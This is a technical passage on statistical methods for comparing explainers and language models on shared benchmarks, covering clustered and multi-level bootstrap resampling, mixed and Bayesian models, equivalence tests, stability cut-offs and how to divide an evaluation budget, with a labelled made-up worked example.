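Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested how faithfully language models explain their own answers. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and asked the model again. If the answer changed, the word mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. One of their scores is the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

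They tested 20,000 insertions on each dataset. ComVE, a test of common sense, has only 999 original examples, so each one received about 20 insertions. Results for the same example are correlated because they share nearly all their text. For ComVE, the clustered bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw 999 examples at random from the 999, allowing repeats.
2. Collect all the insertions for each example drawn. If an example comes up twice, include its insertions twice.
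3. Compute the score from all the collected insertions.
4. Repeat these steps many times.
5. Take the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval.

The clustered standard error that Miller recommends solves the same problem for averages, but Siegel and colleagues used the bootstrap because some of their scores, including this one, are correlations.

The effect of the grouping grows with the number of insertions per example. If results for the same example have a correlation of 0.1 and each example has 20 insertions, the correct interval for an average score is about 1.7 times as wide as the naive one. With the same correlation, it is only about 5% wider on e-SNLI, which has 9,842 examples and so about two insertions for each.

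Siegel and colleagues used only 100 resamples, so each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme resamples and has a random error of about a quarter of a standard error. Krishnamachari suggests 10,000 resamples, which would reduce this error by a factor of ten. The extra resamples take little compute because they reuse stored results.

Even 20,000 insertions can leave few informative cases. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions, or about 280, changed a large Qwen model's answer. Any estimate of how often the model's explanations mention the inserted words that changed its answer comes from those 280 cases.

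To compare two explainers, the researcher keeps both explainers' scores with each example and computes the difference in every resample. This preserves the pairing.

### Resampling trained models too

The same idea extends to model noise. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds and introduced the Multi-Bootstrap. For explainers, we would put the paired differences in a grid with a row for each trained model and a column for each instance. Each resample draws rows and columns separately, allowing repeats, and averages the cells where they meet. With only one trained model, the interval leaves out model noise.

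Averaging over the trained models and then resampling only the instances would hide the variation between models. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term records, reports an average effect of 0.0037 in one comparison with five training seeds. When the researchers averaged over seeds and resampled only households, the 95% interval was 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they resampled the seeds as well, it widened to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect.

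Resampling works poorly with very few trained models. With three models, one resample in nine contains the same model three times, and on average the resamples understate the variance between models by a third.

### Choosing a test

| Method | What it assumes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t interval | Independent instances, and an average difference that roughly follows a bell curve | One trained model, ungrouped instances, no extreme differences |
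| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Independent instances, and differences that are symmetric around zero if the explainers are equal | A few extreme differences, when typical performance matters more than the average |
| Mixed model | Effects of instances, groups and trained models that follow bell curves, with a term for each | Many explainers, groups of unequal size, several trained models |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | A similar structure, plus a starting assumption (a prior) about each unknown quantity | Few groups or trained models, or right-or-wrong scores |

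The signed-rank test can favour an explainer that wins on most images but has the lower average score. If explainer A beats explainer B by 0.02 on 80 of 100 images and loses by 0.10 on the other 20, A's average is 0.004 lower, but the test favours A with a p-value of about 0.009. A paper that ranks explainers by average score should therefore test the difference in averages.

The signed-rank test also needs enough pairs. With five trained models, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. As *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* notes, the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if all five models agree.

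A mixed model splits each score into an average for the explainer, random effects for the instance and its group, and a remainder. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fitted such a model to the scores of six language models that had answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. The first attempt had a random effect for the subject but none for the question, and the standard error of a difference between two language models was 0.0157, nearly as large as if they had answered different questions. Adding the question effect reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test.

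If one language model is stronger in law and another in chemistry, their difference varies between subjects. Even the better version of the formula has no term for this, so its standard error is too small for a claim about other subjects. The same applies to explainers tested on several networks. An effect that raises both explainers' scores on one network cancels out of their difference, so the mixed model needs a term that lets A's advantage over B vary between networks.

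Mixed models can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes found that the software estimated the variance between groups as zero, even though the data contained groups. This is a particular risk with three or four trained models.

A Bayesian hierarchical model allows for a range of plausible variances rather than a single estimate. It also moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, most of all when the group has little data, which is called partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses such a model for repeated answers to the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian approach for small tests with grouped questions, because even the clustered standard error gave intervals with the wrong coverage in their simulations. With only three trained models, however, the result depends heavily on the prior, so the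 researcher should show how the interval changes under another reasonable prior.

The choice of method matters less for simple designs. Mandujano Reyes shows that with two language models and ungrouped questions, the standard analysis of variance is equivalent to a paired t-test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) mostly recommends non-Bayesian methods, but argues that omitting uncertainty estimates is a much bigger problem than the choice between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods.

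### Working one table to a verdict

In a made-up benchmark, explainers A, B and C have average scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.53. Each average covers the same 100 instances on the same three trained models. For every pair of explainers, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.22 over instances (after averaging over the models) and 0.02 over models (after averaging over the instances). The standard error of an average difference is

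√(0.22²/100 + 0.02²/3) = √(0.000484 + 0.000133) = 0.025

This gives the intervals in the third column below.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval | More cautious interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.02 | −0.029 to 0.069 | −0.046 to 0.086 | Undecided |
| A − C | 0.09 | 0.041 to 0.139 | 0.024 to 0.156 | A is better |
| B − C | 0.07 | 0.021 to 0.119 | 0.004 to 0.136 | B is better |

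The p-values are 0.42, 0.0003 and 0.005, so both results against C remain significant after a Holm correction for three tests.

The ordinary intervals are too narrow because three models are too few to estimate the model noise well. If the models' average differences are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value from 0.010 to 0.126. If the true value were 0.06, the standard error would be 0.041, and B's lead over C would no longer be significant.

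The more cautious intervals allow for this by using a separate Student's t factor for each source of noise. For 100 instances, the factor is 1.98 and the half-width is 1.98 × 0.022 = 0.044. For three models, the factor is 4.30 and the half-width is 4.30 × 0.0115 = 0.050. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.066, so the combined interval is ±0.066. A and B still beat C, but B only narrowly, so it would be worth training a few more models before publishing the claim that B beats C.

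A non-significant difference between A and B does not show that they are equivalent. To show that, we first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference we would ignore, say 0.03. We then usually run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference above 0.03 and one against a difference below −0.03. Both tests succeed only if the 90% interval lies between those limits. Here the interval runs from −0.021 to 0.061, so A could be better than B by about twice the margin.

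If A and B were truly equal, we would have at most a 66% chance of showing equivalence with three models, however many instances we used. We would have an 80% chance with ten models and about 740 shared instances.

A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. With 10,000 images, even a difference of 0.005 could be significant. Comparing the interval with the margin shows whether the difference is likely to be large enough. A's ordinary interval against C lies entirely above the margin of 0.03, so A's advantage probably matters. B is also better than C, but its advantage could be as small as 0.021, which is below the margin.

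Statistics can't determine the margin. In this example, an advantage of 0.03 means the better explainer does better on about 55% of instances. This might justify switching to an explainer that runs equally fast, but not to one that takes ten times as long. Someone choosing between A and B today could reasonably pick the faster one.

### Published cut-offs for stability

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reporting scores of feature descriptions, which they call the Stability Check. The researcher repeats the evaluation while varying one part of the pipeline, by default the random draw of example texts. The metric passes if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as random lists would.

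The check takes little effort and would have revealed the unstable scores in their own study. But the overlap requirement is very lenient for short lists. With N features and lists of the top k, the Jaccard index expected by chance is k/(2N − k). For the top ten of 250 features, this is 0.020, and a list passes at twice that, 0.041. Two lists that share only one feature out of ten have an index of 0.053, so a metric could pass even if nine of the ten features changed with every draw. For the top 50, passing requires about 18 shared features. Reporting the number of shared features would be clearer.

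A metric with a low ICC can still be useful, because averaging over several draws makes the scores more consistent. Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18 between draws, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over 14 draws would reach 0.75. The ICC concerns single features, so it is little help in judging whether one sparse autoencoder has a higher average than another. It is better to score both autoencoders on every draw and report how much the difference between their averages varies.

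The same study's Minimum Reporting Checklist asks for five things:

- the corpus
- the number of example texts and how the researchers selected them
- the number of draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability.

These are all useful, but the list omits the scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed and acknowledge as an untested source of variation. It also omits the number of features, the minimum number of activating texts per feature and the number of trained autoencoders. Readers need these to calculate a standard error or repeat the evaluation.

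For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Circuits with 100 edges could therefore differ in 11 of them and still pass, but circuits with seven edges would fail if a single edge were replaced. The cut-off should depend on the size of the circuit, or the paper should list how often each edge appears, as Parekh proposes.

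The cut-off also applies only to the circuit's structure, which can vary while the circuit's accuracy stays steady. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the variation in circuit error as well, and repeating the search with other settings and other ways of corrupting the prompts.

### Reading a paper that gives only averages

If a paper gives the number of instances but no spread, we can use a standard deviation from similar work. With the value of 0.22 used above, a paired difference must exceed about 0.44/√n to be significant. This threshold is 0.062 for 50 instances, 0.044 for 100 and 0.014 for 1,000. These thresholds leave out model noise, so they are too low for claims about retrained networks. A lead of 0.003 on 100 instances is best treated as undecided, even if it is in bold in the table.

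Researchers can also check a difference across several datasets by treating each dataset as one observation. If A has the higher average on all eight datasets, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.008. The p-value is 0.07 for seven out of eight and 0.29 for six out of eight. This tests whether A's advantage carries over to other datasets, which is often what readers want to know. It assumes that the datasets are reasonably independent and that the researchers did not choose them after seeing the results.

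### Spending a fixed budget

The best use of a budget depends on the claim. For a claim about one existing network, nearly all of it should go on new instances. For a claim about retrained networks in general, the researcher has to balance the cost of training against the cost of scoring. The best number of instances per network is approximately

n = √[(variance within a network / variance between networks) × (cost of a network / cost of an instance)]

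In the earlier example, the paired differences had a variance of 0.05 within a network, including run noise, and 0.0004 between networks. Suppose training a network takes as much compute as scoring both explainers on 1,000 instances. The formula then gives about 350 instances per network. The table compares several ways to divide the compute needed to score both explainers on 10,000 instances, with new instances for each network.

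| Networks trained | Instances per network | Standard error for retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 2,333 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 428 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 111 | 0.010 |

Seven networks do best, but anything from five to nine is nearly as good, so rough estimates of the variances are enough for planning.

A similar formula gives the best number of runs per instance, which is √[(run variance / instance variance) × (cost of an instance / cost of a run)]. With variances of 0.02 for runs and 0.03 for instances, one run is best if new instances are free. If an expert has to label each instance, at ten times the cost of a run, two or three runs are best. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, ran each model five times on 820 tasks and found that a single run would have given nearly the same ranking. For a ranking like that, the researchers would have done better to spend the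 money for the four extra runs on new tasks, if they could write them cheaply enough.

Researchers can also decide how many results to collect as they go. *Knowing When to Stop* and *Don't Pass@k* both describe continuing until the estimates are precise enough. This is reasonable if the researcher sets the target interval width in advance. It is not reasonable to stop as soon as the difference becomes significant, because every extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced looks, two equally good explainers would appear significantly different about 14% of the time instead of 5%.
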